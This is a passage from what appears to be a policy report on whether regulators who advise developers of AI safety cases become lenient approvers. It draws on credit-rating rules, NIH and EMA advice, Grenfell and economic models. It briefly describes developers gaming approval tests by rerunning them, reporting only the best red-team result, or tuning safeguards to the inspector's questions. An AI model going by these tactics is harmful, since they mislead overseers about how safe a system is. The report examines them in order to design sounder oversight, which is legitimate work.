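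The SEC still meant to let agencies explain their results. An agency may run a pool of loans through its model, report the expected losses and discuss which features of the loans produced the result. It may even tell the sponsor, the bank assembling the pool, that too many of the loans come from one region for the pool to get the rating the bank wants. But the agency breaks the rule if an analyst recommends how to change the mix of loans. The sponsor has to decide what to change itself, and the agency then runs the new pool through the model as if it were a new transaction.

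Some people argued that sponsors should not be able to adjust the pool at all once the rating process had started. The SEC disagreed, because a sponsor that couldn't adjust the pool might end up with securities nobody would buy. It also noted that agencies generally let sponsors use their models beforehand, and thought this openness was good for the market. But a sponsor with access to the model can try one pool after another until it gets the rating it wants, and the resulting pool may exploit the model's mistakes. The rule keeps the agency from judging its own advice, but it doesn't prevent this kind of trial and error. An AI developer could do the same thing by rerunning an approver's test until a version of its system passed.

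Several agencies wanted the SEC to let them disclose and manage the conflict, for example by separating the advisers from the raters. The SEC replied that an agency could not stay objective about its own work, and that an affiliate's financial interest in good ratings could pressure analysts despite any internal barrier. It was less strict about fees. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an agency may take money from the issuers whose securities it rates if it discloses and manages the conflict, but it may not issue a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC evidently believed that self-review was harder to manage than ordinary payment, though this was a judgement about how analysts would behave, not an experimental finding.

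The SEC acknowledged in its proposal that the line between feedback and recommendations "may be hard to draw in some cases". The law firm Mayer Brown, in a summary on Mondaq (2009), expected that the distinction would take some time to work out in practice. The SEC suggested that agencies publish more about their methods so that they would have less to explain in private.

### Dividing the work at a funder

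The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, assigns advising applicants and scientific review to different people. Programme officers talk to researchers before they apply, for instance to discuss whether a project fits an institute's priorities. Scientific review officers recruit scientists, mostly from outside NIH, to score the applications. They also check these scientists for conflicts of interest and run their meetings. A programme officer may listen to the discussion but does not take part in the scoring. Afterwards, the programme officer can help the applicant understand the criticism and decide whether to apply again.

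She can therefore suggest a change to the project without having to score it. She still has some part in the decision, because programme staff recommend which of the scored applications an institute should fund. If she has spent a year encouraging an applicant, she may well argue for the grant, but both she and the institute's leadership can see a score that she couldn't influence.

An approver of safety cases could copy NIH's division of labour, but not everything else about NIH's system would suit safety cases. NIH's reviewers mostly judge whether research is worth doing, and a bad decision usually wastes money. They also compare many applications at once, which helps them notice a weak one. An approver may see only a few safety cases a year and has to decide whether each is good enough on its own merits.

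### Testing the line

Suppose the developer of an AI assistant tested its safeguards on tasks that took half an hour, but its customers will leave the assistant working for days. An approver could write, "your evidence does not cover long tasks". Or it could write, "add this classifier and we will accept it". (A classifier, in this context, is a second program that checks the assistant's work and blocks anything that looks harmful.)

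The first comment is a diagnosis, closely resembling the SEC's example of a pool with too many loans from one region. European Accreditation's guidance would probably allow it too. A notified body could make a similar comment about a medical device, though only after receiving an application. The developer can run longer tests, limit the assistant to short tasks or argue that the existing evidence is enough. Whatever the developer chooses, the approver won't have to defend a remedy it suggested itself.

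The second comment would break the rules for certifiers, notified bodies and rating agencies. Section 201 probably wouldn't cover it unless the reviewer went on to build the classifier. An NIH programme officer could suggest it to an applicant but couldn't promise that the reviewers would like it.

A regulator that tells a developer "Add this classifier and we will accept it" is both suggesting a fix and agreeing in advance to accept it, but it can do either without the other. It could mention classifiers as one option without promising anything, or promise to accept any safeguard that stopped 99% of harmful requests in a week-long test. Such a promise leaves the design to the developer, who can still fail the test, and whether it is wise depends on how good the test is.

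The rules are better at keeping approvers from suggesting fixes than at keeping them from committing themselves early. Suppose the developer comes up with the classifier and asks whether the approver considers it suitable, as BSI would allow. If the approver says yes, it hasn't suggested anything, but it may later be reluctant to withdraw that view. The classifier and the approver's commitment to it could be almost the same as if the approver had suggested it.

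An approver can also end up designing part of a safety case by explaining what is wrong with it. If it rejects longer tests, then a time limit, then human monitoring, it has in effect told the developer to add a classifier. Or it might mention that two other developers solved the problem with a classifier, much as HSE mentioned the Finnish reactor's hardware backup. European Accreditation would probably call that recommending a solution, while the approver might reply that it was only describing accepted practice. To judge which description is fairer, an outsider would need to see the whole exchange, including the proposals the approver rejected. The Medical Device Coordination Group expects notified bodies to document the main topics of each dialogue, but a list of topics would not show whether the approver or the developer thought of the classifier.

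## Why might helping with a case weaken the approval, or strengthen it?

It hardly matters who first thought of the classifier if it works or the approver would notice that it doesn't. But a comment on a draft could both make the system safer and make the approver worse at judging it. Whether this leads to more or fewer false approvals (approvals of cases whose safety claim is unsound) depends on which effect is larger.

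### How helping could weaken judgement

Suppose an inspector advises the developer of the AI assistant to add a classifier, and the developer does. The self-review threat applies, but she also knows what she wanted the classifier for, which should help her notice if the developer built it badly. If she asked for a safeguard that fails in different circumstances from the existing one, and the developer trained both on the same examples, she will probably object. She is less likely to ask whether a classifier was the right remedy.

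She could also become lenient without having suggested anything. If she has spent eight months reading drafts, a rejection may make that time look wasted to her and her manager, even if she knows she can't get it back whatever she decides. But those months have also taught her a lot about the system, so her confidence may be justified. An outsider who learns only that she approved the case after eight months can't tell whether it is.

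Long contact with a developer may also lead an approver to see the problem the way the developer does. If the draft safety case is about novice attackers, she could spend weeks discussing whether the red team was more skilled than a novice and never ask whether professional criminals will use the assistant too. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had the same worry. But an approver who joins early can dispute the choice of attacker before the developer has run any tests. If she first objects when the case is finished, the developer would have to redo most of the work, and she may settle for less.

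Developers learn what the approver tends to look for. If the inspector always asks about harmful requests in English, the developer has a reason to strengthen the English safeguards and neglect other languages. The inspector would like the next draft better, but attackers could switch to Portuguese. How much this matters depends on how well the inspector's questions cover the hazard. A developer who prepares for every attack that a skilled red team can devise has probably made the assistant safer, whatever the motive. The approver can also keep some of its tests secret, though it then can't fully explain why the assistant failed them.

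An approver who has encouraged a developer may also be reluctant to reject the result because rejection could be unfair. The developer may have spent a year and a lot of money on a design that the approver called promising. Other developers will hear about the rejection and trust the approver's advice less. Some reluctance is therefore useful, because developers wouldn't invest based on advice that the approver felt free to disregard. The reluctance becomes dangerous if it leads the approver to accept a design that new evidence shows is unsafe.

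All of this is plausible, but only studies of real reviewers can show how large the effects are.

### What there is to gain

Helping with a case can strengthen the approval, because an approver who reads drafts sees more of the work. If the developer ran its red-team test ten times and reported only the best result, an approver who had followed the work would know about the other nine.

Economists who model this kind of situation disagree about whether it is always better for the decision-maker to watch the experiments. *Whose Bias?* (2021) describes two papers that find, surprisingly, that private experiments may be better than public ones. A third finds private experiments unambiguously bad for the decision-maker. In that paper the experimenter already has some information and wants the same decision whatever the truth is, which seems a lot like the position of a developer seeking approval.

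Early advice can also lead to cheaper repairs, and a real repair makes the system safer even if the approver later misjudges the case. Better judgement by the approver can prevent harm only when the approver decides the case.

Early contact can save the developer from preparing a hopeless submission and the regulator from a long review, which leaves the regulator more time for other cases. But giving advice also takes time, and a developer who expects the regulator to find the flaws may submit a rougher draft.

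### Leniency and effort

Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón (2022), in *The Perils of Friendly Oversight*, model how a reviewer's attitude affects the work it reviews. A politician drafts a reform, an expert authority examines it, and a constituency, such as a legislature, decides whether to approve it. The harder the politician works, the more likely the reform is to be good. The constituency sees only how the authority examines reforms and what it reports, not the reform's quality or the politician's effort.

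A friendly authority, one that wants the reform to pass, reports every good reform as good. It also reports some bad ones as good, as many as it can without making the constituency ignore its reports. The politician expects this and so puts less work into the reform.

The paper's equations show how large the effect can be. This example uses the effort costs from one of its diagrams and assumes that the constituency approves any reform that is at least 50% likely to be good. With a truthful authority, the politician works until the reform has a 75% chance of being good, and the constituency approves only good reforms. With a friendly authority, the chance of a good reform falls to about 35%, and the authority passes about 54% of the bad ones. The constituency then approves about 70% of reforms, slightly less than the 75% it approves with a truthful authority, and half of the reforms it approves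 are bad.

With the same numbers but a hostile authority, the only stable outcome is that the politician does no work and the constituency approves nothing. Gerardi and colleagues find that a hostile authority can get more reforms approved than a friendly one, but only if the constituency's threshold is low enough and effort responds strongly to incentives.

In joint shaping, the developer would take the politician's role and the inspector would take the authority's. The comparison works only if helping makes the inspector want the case to succeed, since the model's authority is friendly from the start and gives no advice. The model's politician also decides how hard to work before learning how the authority will examine the reform. Gerardi and colleagues note that if the politician knew the procedure first, a friendly authority would produce the highest chance of approval, because it could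 copy any other authority's procedure. An approver that publishes its tests in advance is closer to that situation, though a higher chance of approval needn't mean safer systems.

### Agreeing in advance how much evidence is enough

An approver can also influence a developer's effort by saying beforehand what evidence will suffice. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) analyses such promises, with drug approval as its main example.

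In the model, a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The developer and the approver start with the same estimate, q, of the probability that it is good. The developer can pay for research, whose results both sides see. The results arrive continuously and are noisy, but on average they raise q if the product is good and lower it if the product is bad. The developer gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The approver gains from approving a good product, loses from approving a bad one, and pays nothing for the research. Both prefer to gain sooner rather than later.

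If the approver had to decide immediately, it would approve whenever the expected gain was at least as large as the expected loss. Suppose that a wrong approval costs it nine times what a right one gains. Its cutoff is then 90%, because that is the value of q at which:

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 9 = 0.

The developer continues its research until q either rises to a bar at which the approver will approve or falls so low that continuing isn't worth the cost. Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of setting the bar:

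- **A single application.** The developer stops as soon as q reaches 90%, since that is enough to get approval. The approver has to take it or leave it, so it accepts.
- **Repeated requests.** The approver can ask for more research, and does so because the developer pays. The bar rises above 90%. Approval now takes longer and costs more, so the developer gives up sooner when results are bad.
- **A promise in advance.** The approver announces the bar before research begins. Unless q starts out very high or very low, it chooses one above 90% but below what it would insist on without a promise. The lower bar encourages the developer to persevere, and the approver gains more from the extra research than it loses by being slightly less strict.

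They match these to the history of American drug regulation. Before 1938, companies could sell a drug and leave doctors and patients to decide whether to use it based on the available evidence. The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act led to a regulator that could ask for more data, and amendments in 1962 let it set standards before research started.

False approvals are most common with a single application and least common with repeated requests, while the reverse is true of good products that developers abandon too early. Suppose, for example, that research is free, nobody minds waiting and 700 of 1,000 products are good. With a single application and a 90% cutoff, the approver accepts all 700 good products and about 78 bad ones. If the approver could choose the cutoff itself, it would require certainty and make no mistakes.

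Real research is expensive, which can reverse the ranking. The promise still leaves both sides better off than repeated requests do. But Henry and Ottaviani find that if research or delay is costly enough, society does best with the single application, because the approver ignores the developer's costs and gains. They count a dollar of the developer's profit the same as a dollar of harm to the public, which a safety regulator might not accept.

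The approver may also regret its promise. The best bar depends on the starting estimate, so if early results are good, the approver would like to raise the bar. If developers expect that, the promise no longer encourages them. This is a good reason for an approver to hesitate to reject what it has encouraged. The model also gives a reason to be lenient after bad news. Henry and Ottaviani cite work by McClellan in which the approver's best policy is to lower the bar gradually whenever the developer would otherwise give up, though never below the approver's own cutoff. To an outsider, this would look the same as an approver becoming lenient toward a developer it had worked with for months.

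The approver can also promise a stricter bar than it would otherwise use. This may be the better choice if the approver takes the developer's research costs into account and the product will sell for a high price, because a stricter bar discourages wasteful trials.

In the model, an approver therefore has a reason to agree on the evidence before the tests, but no reason to suggest a design, because the product's quality never changes and advice can't improve it. The approver also interprets every result correctly, however long it has worked with the developer, so a false approval comes from the standard of evidence it accepted and never from bias. The model also assumes that developers can't hide results. Henry and Ottaviani say that the outcome would be the same if the developer saw the results privately and could prove them, provided that the approver knew how long the research had lasted.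 An approver who knew about all ten red-team tests would meet that condition, but one who saw only the best result would not.

### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

In joint shaping, the inspector has to look both for ways to make the case succeed and for reasons to reject it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be hard to motivate one person to look for evidence on both sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends that model.

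Suppose the AI assistant is already on limited release, and the approver can widen the release, withdraw the assistant or leave things as they are. There may be a strong reason to widen the release, a strong reason to withdraw the assistant, both or neither. If the approver learns of only one reason, it acts on that reason. If it learns of both or neither, it changes nothing.

Each search takes effort, which the approver can't verify, and it can't write a contract that depends on the evidence itself. It can only tie the investigator's reward to the decision. Suppose that each search has a 30% chance of finding a reason. A neutral investigator who looks for one reason has a 30% chance of changing the decision. If she looks for both, the chance that she finds exactly one is:

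2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.

The second search costs as much as the first but raises her chance of earning the reward by only 12 percentage points, because the two findings sometimes cancel out. The approver therefore has to offer a reward of about 8.3 times the cost of a search (1 ÷ 0.12) to make the second search worthwhile for her. She would earn that reward 42% of the time, so the approver would pay, on average, 3.5 times the cost of a search for work that costs her twice the cost of a search.

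Using two advocates costs less than using a single investigator. One advocate gets a reward if the approver widens the release, the other if it withdraws the assistant. Each earns the reward 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7), so a reward of about 4.8 just covers the cost of one search. The approver pays 2 on average and gets both searches. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no reward for a changed decision would persuade the single investigator to do both, because the second search would not make a change more likely.

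Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that the model lets the decision-maker commit to payments that depend on the outcome. Regulators often can't do this. The European Union, for instance, forbids such payments to people who assess medical devices. A critic could instead earn a reputation for finding flaws, but that reward would be less precise.

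Beniers and colleagues add that the order of the searches matters when there is time for more than one attempt. If both advocates search at once and one finds something early, the other will stop unless she gets a reward for keeping things as they are, and that reward sometimes goes to an advocate who did nothing. If one advocate searches first and the other responds, the decision-maker can set the second reward after seeing what the first search found, which is cheaper. But this takes longer or leaves less time for each search. Safety cases already follow this order when the developer makes its argument and a critic then attacks it.

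*Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) shows that one unbiased inquiry can sometimes yield more information than two opposed parties. According to the paper, an earlier model by Shin had concluded that two opposed parties always serve a decision-maker better than her own inquiry.

A developer already argues for approval, and an inspector who helps improve its safety case joins that side. Flaws in the case may then go unnoticed unless someone else has a reason to look for them. This supports appointing a critic, but it doesn't require the approver to stop helping.

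The comparison with safety cases is imperfect, because a developer can restrict what a critic sees, while the agents in the restated model cannot conceal or forge evidence. Good and bad findings about safety also don't offset each other as neatly as they do in the model. If a critic finds a way to bypass every safeguard, a good test result elsewhere doesn't make up for it. And in the restated model, as in Henry and Ottaviani's, nobody can fix a flaw and come back with a better system.

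### A thousand safety cases

Neither model includes both repair and biased judgement, but a simple calculation can. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 safety cases, 300 are unsound. A detached reviewer, who gives no advice, approves 90% of the sound cases and rejects 80% of the unsound ones. She therefore approves 630 sound cases and 60 unsound ones, so 8.7% of the cases she approves are unsound.

Now suppose that the reviewer comments on drafts and her advice makes half of the unsound cases sound, leaving 850 sound cases and 150 unsound ones. The table shows the results if she still spots unsound cases as well as before, and if helping makes her miss more of them. It also covers adding a second reviewer and repairs that are only cosmetic. All the numbers are invented.

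| | Unsound cases | False approvals | All approvals | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, 80% detection | 300 | 60 | 690 | 8.7% |
| Half repaired, 80% detection | 150 | 30 | 795 | 3.8% |
| Half repaired, 40% detection | 150 | 90 | 855 | 10.5% |
| Half repaired, 40% detection, second reviewer | 150 | 18 | about 707 | 2.5% |
| Cosmetic repair of half | 300 | 150 | 780 | 19.2% |

If detection stays at 80%, advice halves the number of false approvals and adds 135 correct approvals. If detection falls to 40%, there are 30 more false approvals than without advice, even though the advice has turned half of the bad systems into good ones.

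The number of false approvals is the same with or without advice if the reviewer's detection rate with advice is 60%, because missing 40% of 150 unsafe cases and missing 20% of 300 both produce 60 false approvals. Their share of all approvals is unchanged at a lower detection rate, about 51%, because the reviewer also approves more sound cases with advice. If detection is 55%, about 68 of 833 approvals are false, or 8.1%. More unsafe systems are then approved than without advice, but a customer who picks an approved system at random is slightly less likely to get an unsafe one. A regulator that wants to limit total harm should look at the number of false approvals, while a customer deciding how far to trust an approval should look at the share.

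The break-even point also depends on what share of the unsound cases the advice repairs. If it repairs a quarter of them, the reviewer has to catch about 73% of the rest to keep the number of false approvals at 60. If it repairs three quarters, catching 20% of the rest is enough. At least by this measure, very good advice can therefore make up for the approver becoming quite a poor judge.

### Cosmetic repair

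The advice might improve the document without changing the system. A developer could replace a weak test with one that looks more rigorous, or rewrite the argument so that the gap is harder to see. Suppose all 300 unsound cases stay unsound, but 150 of them now look sound, and the reviewer catches only 20% of those. She approves 120 of them and 30 of the other 150, so almost one approval in five is false.

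This is the worst result in the table, and it doesn't require any bias. The reviewer still catches unpolished cases as well as she did before, but she has taught some developers what a convincing case looks like.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer could catch unsound cases that the first one misses. If advice repairs half of the unsound cases and the first reviewer's detection rate falls to 40%, she passes 765 sound cases and 90 unsound ones. These go to a colleague who gave no advice and is as accurate as the original detached reviewer. He catches 80% of the unsound cases, so 18 get through. He also rejects about 77 of the sound ones, which is a drawback if the systems are useful.

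The figure of 18 assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent. If the first reviewer also missed every unsound case that the second misses, 30 get through. That is still far fewer than 90, because the second reviewer is much more accurate in this example.

He would be much less useful against cosmetic repair. If he wrongly accepts polished cases as often as she does, 102 of the 669 approvals (15.2%) would still be false, even if the two made their errors independently. They probably wouldn't, since both would be reading the same polished argument. He might do better if he ran his own tests.

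A second reviewer who wants the same outcome as the first may add little. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) considers two perfectly informed experts who can withhold information from a decision-maker, and shows that consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction. The result doesn't carry over directly, because those experts mislead on purpose, while an inspector who judges her own advice too kindly may be sincere. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) studies a leader who can consult an adviser with similar views, whose information may overlap with the leader's own, or a more biased one with independent information. An approver faces a similar choice between a close colleague and an outside critic whose job is to find fault.

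### What evidence would have to measure

To find out whether joint shaping does more good than harm, someone would have to estimate:

- how many cases would be unsound without advice, and whether developers submit worse drafts when they expect help;
- how many unsound cases the advice truly repairs, and how many it only makes more convincing;
- how many of the remaining unsound cases the approver catches, compared with a reviewer who gave no advice;
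- how many sound cases each of them rejects;
- how often a second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first.

Approval rates are much easier to collect, but they don't show whether helping weakens or strengthens the approval. In the example, the approver accepts 795 cases if the advice works and her judgement stays as good as before, and 780 if half of the unsound cases get cosmetic repairs. An outsider would see nearly the same approval rate in both situations, although the share of false approvals is five times as high in the second.

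Researchers would need a way to identify unsound cases without relying on the approver's opinion. They could wait for accidents, but these may be rare and take years to happen. They could also plant known flaws in realistic cases, assign reviewers at random either to advise on the drafts or to see only the finished versions, and count how many flaws each group finds.

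## Do applicants who take a regulator's advice submit better cases?

Drug companies that follow advice from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) get their medicines approved far more often than those that ignore it, but companies that merely ask for advice do little better than those that never ask. The EMA advises companies on how to test a medicine and later assesses the results, so its records offer some of the best statistics on what happens when an approver helps applicants.

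### How EMA's advice works

A company sends EMA specific questions, such as whether a trial should compare its drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, along with its proposed approach. A working party of outside experts and regulators prepares a reply within 70 days. The advice isn't legally binding. *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (Regnström, 2017) describes it as advice about development plans, not an early evaluation of the data.

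EMA's committee for human medicines approves the advice and later assesses the medicine. It then makes a recommendation to the European Commission, which takes the formal decision. Some members of the working party also sit on the committee. In a comment on the European Ombudsman's inquiry into these arrangements, EURORDIS (2019), an alliance of patient groups, pointed out that the same people can take part in both the advice and the final evaluation.

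### Approval rates with and without advice

Regnström's talk drew on an analysis of 188 applications that EMA decided between 2004 and 2007. Hofer and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, did a similar analysis of 232 applications from 2008 to 2012. Both analyses looked at whether a company had followed the advice on three features of its main trials: the primary endpoint (the main result the trial measures), the comparator (what the other group of patients receives) and the statistical methods. The table shows how many applications succeeded. The counts for the earlier period are derived from the published odds ratios.

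| | 2004–2007 | 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 38 of 39 (97%) | about 75 of 88 (85%) |
| Did not follow it | 6 of 20 (30%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Had no relevant advice | 93 of 129 (72%) | 62 of 89 (70%) |

In the earlier period, the odds of approval were 38 to 1 for companies that followed the advice and 93 to 36 for companies that had none, an odds ratio of 14.7. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 111, because only one application from a company that followed the advice failed.

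Comparing the first two rows makes advice look most valuable, but a company can't choose in advance to be in the first row. It decides whether to follow the advice after hearing it, and it may refuse because it can't afford a bigger trial. Measuring the effect of asking for advice requires combining the two groups. In the earlier period, 75% of the companies with advice succeeded, against 72% of those without. In the later period, the figures were 74% and 70%, and the group with advice included 25 applications that the researchers could not classify as following it or not. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

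Hofer and colleagues also recorded what the advisers thought of the original trial designs in 118 applications: 39 were acceptable and 79 unacceptable. Of the 79 companies with an unacceptable design, 50 changed it as advised, and 43 of those (86%) got approval. Of the 29 that did not, only 12 (41%) got approval. Companies that changed an unacceptable design as advised got approval about as often as those that kept an acceptable one (32 of 38, or 84%).

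Companies also followed advice more often when they got it before their main trials (78%) than when the trials were already under way (64%). Of the ten companies that got advice during their trials and did not follow it, only two got approval. Once a trial had begun, a company may have been unable to change it without starting again.

### Better evidence, better companies or kinder assessors

The simplest explanation is that the advice improves trials. A trial with a meaningful endpoint and a suitable comparator gives a clearer answer, so the committee has less to object to. Hofer and colleagues found that applications that followed the advice drew an average of 5.2 major objections, compared with 9.6 for those that did not, and took 367 days to assess instead of 428.

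But the same figures suggest that these companies were better in other ways. The researchers had checked compliance only on the design of clinical trials, and yet the biggest difference was in objections about manufacturing quality and laboratory studies:

| Average number of major objections | Followed the advice | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and laboratory studies | 1.64 | 4.25 |
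| Clinical efficacy | 2.66 | 3.91 |
| Clinical safety | 0.86 | 1.42 |

A better trial endpoint doesn't make a factory more reliable. Some of these companies may have followed advice about manufacturing too. But companies with the money and staff to redesign a trial probably also tend to have their manufacturing in order.

In the analysis of 2004–2007, larger companies were more likely both to follow advice and to get approval. Large companies that received advice followed it 84% of the time, medium-sized ones 60% and small ones 25%. *Marketing authorisation of orphan medicines in Europe from 2000 to 2013* (2018), which covered 157 medicines for rare diseases, also found that company size and following advice determined success.

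Following advice still predicted approval after researchers adjusted for company size. EMA presented an unfinished version of the 2004–2007 analysis, covering 148 applications, in which the odds ratio was 9.6 after adjustment for size and two measures of the clinical evidence. The confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 78, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. Size is also a crude measure of competence. Of two companies the same size, the one that runs better trials may also be more willing to take advice.

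The third explanation is the self-review threat, the possibility that the committee is lenient towards designs it has already endorsed. Repaired and unrepaired designs succeeded almost equally often, but this doesn't rule out such leniency, because the advisers had in effect endorsed both by the time of the application. It is some evidence against assessors favouring their own ideas over a company's, since the repaired designs should then have done noticeably better.

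An approval can also be wrong without anyone being lenient. Regnström explains that the advice reflects the standards of evidence that the committee will later apply. Suppose the advisers accept tumour shrinkage as the endpoint for a cancer drug, but patients whose tumours shrink turn out not to live any longer. The company follows the advice, the committee sees the evidence it asked for and approves the medicine, and the approval would count in the statistics as a success for the advice.

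The committee seems able to refuse applications that followed the advice. It turned down, or companies withdrew, about 13 of 88 such applications. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, list the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm among the refusals, although it had been in PRIME, EMA's scheme of extra early support for promising medicines. Early support therefore doesn't guarantee approval, but the committee could still be too lenient with other medicines it helped.

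Differences between companies probably explain much of the gap, better trials plausibly explain some of it, and the figures neither show nor exclude leniency.

The comparison is harder with newer data, because few companies now go without advice. According to *Trends in oncology marketing applications in the European Union*, 92% of recent applications for cancer drugs had it. The few without it may be unusual. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* found that most of the products without advice were not new in their class, so their makers could copy trials that EMA had already accepted. The faults that advice is meant to prevent still occur. Pennings and colleagues, who work for a regulatory consultancy, studied 47 applications that failed between 2021 and 2025 and found serious concerns about study design in 23 of the 31 withdrawals and 13 of the 16 refusals.

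### Building control after Grenfell

England has tried both close contact and distance between regulators and applicants in building control, the system for checking that building work complies with the regulations. In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible cladding, and the local council's building control department had certified the work.

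The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the building control department had failed to check the design properly. It also criticised building control more widely, because officials had come to see themselves as advisers who helped applicants get projects through when they should have been enforcing the rules. Private inspectors also had a commercial reason to please their customers, because they competed with councils for work. These findings are good reason to worry about approvers who act as advisers, but they can't show how much of the harm came from the advice and how much from commercial pressure or poor checking.

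By then the government had set up a Building Safety Regulator, which took over building control for high-rise residential buildings in October 2023. Applicants could no longer choose who checked their work, and they needed the regulator's approval at "Gateway 2" before starting to build. At first the regulator gave applicants little help with individual designs before they applied. It turned down many early applications, and decisions on new buildings often took far longer than the 12 weeks the rules allowed.

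John Palmer, the regulator's operations director, says in British Safety Council's *Building safety in practice* that many early applications had missing documents, contradictory information or designs too unfinished to assess. He concedes that the regulator's own processes also caused unnecessary delay. The regulator has since published more guidance and a checklist, and it talks to applicants earlier. In the 12 weeks to 28 June 2026, it made 368 Gateway 2 decisions and approved 77% of them. For the main types of new building and repair work, it approved around 85% to 90%. The median decision on a new building took 22 weeks, down from 35 to 40 a year earlier.

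Palmer attributes the higher approval rates to better applications, clearer expectations and earlier contact. He may be right, but the regulator made many other changes at the same time. It hired many more staff, including specialists. It also gave applicants dedicated account managers, set up a panel to make its decisions more consistent, and created an Innovation Unit for new buildings, which approved 28 of the 31 applications it decided in May.

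These changes suggest that approvals may have risen because the regulator made fewer mistakes, even if the applications were no better than before. A specialist may recognise that an unusual design is safe when a less experienced assessor would have rejected it. The medicines studies don't bring out this explanation. The regulator may also have lowered its standards, because the government wants 1.5 million new homes and the regulator has had to show that it isn't holding them up. Palmer says that it hasn't lowered them, but the approval rate can't confirm this.

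More of these projects will soon reach Gateway 3, where the regulator decides whether people can move in. Those decisions should show whether builders followed the approved designs. They're a weaker test of the designs themselves, because the same regulator has already accepted them.

### Agreeing before the results exist

Some scientific journals offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers help shape a study without knowing whether their suggestions will make it succeed. Researchers submit their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. Reviewers ask for changes, and if the revised plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. Afterwards, the reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan and drew reasonable conclusions.

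Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports, even though reviewers had helped to shape the Registered Reports.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of topic. Many of the Registered Reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies, and researchers may prefer the format for ideas they doubt. The incentives also differ. Researchers writing an ordinary paper know that a positive result is easier to publish, so they may leave out a failed experiment or try another analysis. They have less reason to do this with a Registered Report, because the journal has already accepted it.

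By contrast, a reviewer who comments on a finished safety case already knows the test results, and they may influence her advice. Suppose the red team for an AI assistant has ten members and three of them get past the safeguards. The reviewer notices that two of the three used to be professional hackers, and suggests excluding them because the claim is only about novices. She may be right, but she might never have looked at their backgrounds if they had failed to get past the safeguards.

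Having several reasonable choices makes this worse. Suppose an unsafe assistant has a 10% chance of passing any one test, and there are five defensible ways to do the test. If the developer and the approver pick one beforehand, the assistant has a 10% chance of passing. If they can see all five results and build the case on the best one, the chance that at least one is a pass is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

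This assumes that the five results are independent. The figure would be lower if they came from the same data, but still above 10%.

An approver can't copy the journals completely, because publishing a negative result does no harm, while releasing an assistant that failed its test might. The approver can commit to the test and the pass mark, as in the promise that Henry and Ottaviani modelled, but must remain free to refuse an assistant that fails. EMA's advice already comes close to this, since it mostly concerns trials that haven't produced results yet, although the committee can still change its mind. An approver who comments on a nearly finished safety case has much less protection against steering it towards the answer everyone hopes for.

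### Looking beyond the approval

Researchers would have to track products after approval to tell whether advice leads to better cases or only to easier approval. If medicines whose developers followed EMA's advice caused fewer unexpected injuries than comparable medicines developed without it, that would be evidence of better cases, while more injuries could mean that the committee had been too lenient. The EMA studies stop at the approval decision, and nobody seems to have made this comparison.

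Withdrawals need careful handling because a company can withdraw an application before the decision or a medicine after approval. Hitsch and Seifert (2026), in *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures*, studied 330 withdrawn applications, and in 72% of them the company gave EMA's evaluation as its reason. Such withdrawals mostly reflect EMA's judgement, so they can't show whether that judgement was right. How they are counted can still change the approval rate considerably. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* lists 104 positive recommendations and seven negative ones, so 94% of the committee's opinions were positive. The rate falls to 79% if the 20 applications withdrawn before an opinion count as failures.

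Withdrawals after approval would be more informative, but they are rare. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs and found that hardly any left the market, though 30% prompted safety warnings to doctors. Commercially successful drugs had more warnings, possibly because more patients took them, giving doctors more chances to notice a problem. A fair comparison would have to allow for how widely doctors prescribed each drug.

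If 4% of medicines without advice had to be withdrawn for safety reasons, and advice halved that rate, a study would need about 1,100 medicines in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. EMA's *Key figures in 2024* reports that EMA recommended 46 medicines with new active substances that year, and that 79% of them had received advice. That leaves about ten without it, and at that rate it would take more than a century to collect 1,100.

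Quicker studies could provide some evidence. Researchers could look at medicines whose makers took advice from EMA alone and check whether regulators elsewhere, who had no part in the trial design, reached the same decision. They could also offer free advice to a random selection of applicants, to separate the effect of the advice from the quality of the companies that seek it. EMA already discounts its advice fees for smaller companies, RAPS reports, so this would not be a big change. In building control, engineers who had never dealt with the applicants could recheck a random sample of approved designs, without knowing which applicants had received help, and count the serious faults the regulator had missed.

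## Are reviewers more lenient towards those who pay them or whom they know?

Auditors report fewer problems when the company they audit chooses and pays them, and inspectors who keep returning to the same factory seem to notice less. A regulator's salaried staff don't depend on an applicant for their income, but they may deal with the same company for years and comment on its drafts. It is much harder to find out whether reviewers are lenient towards their own suggestions, because those who advise a company usually also get to know it, and the company often pays them.

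### Pollution audits in Gujarat

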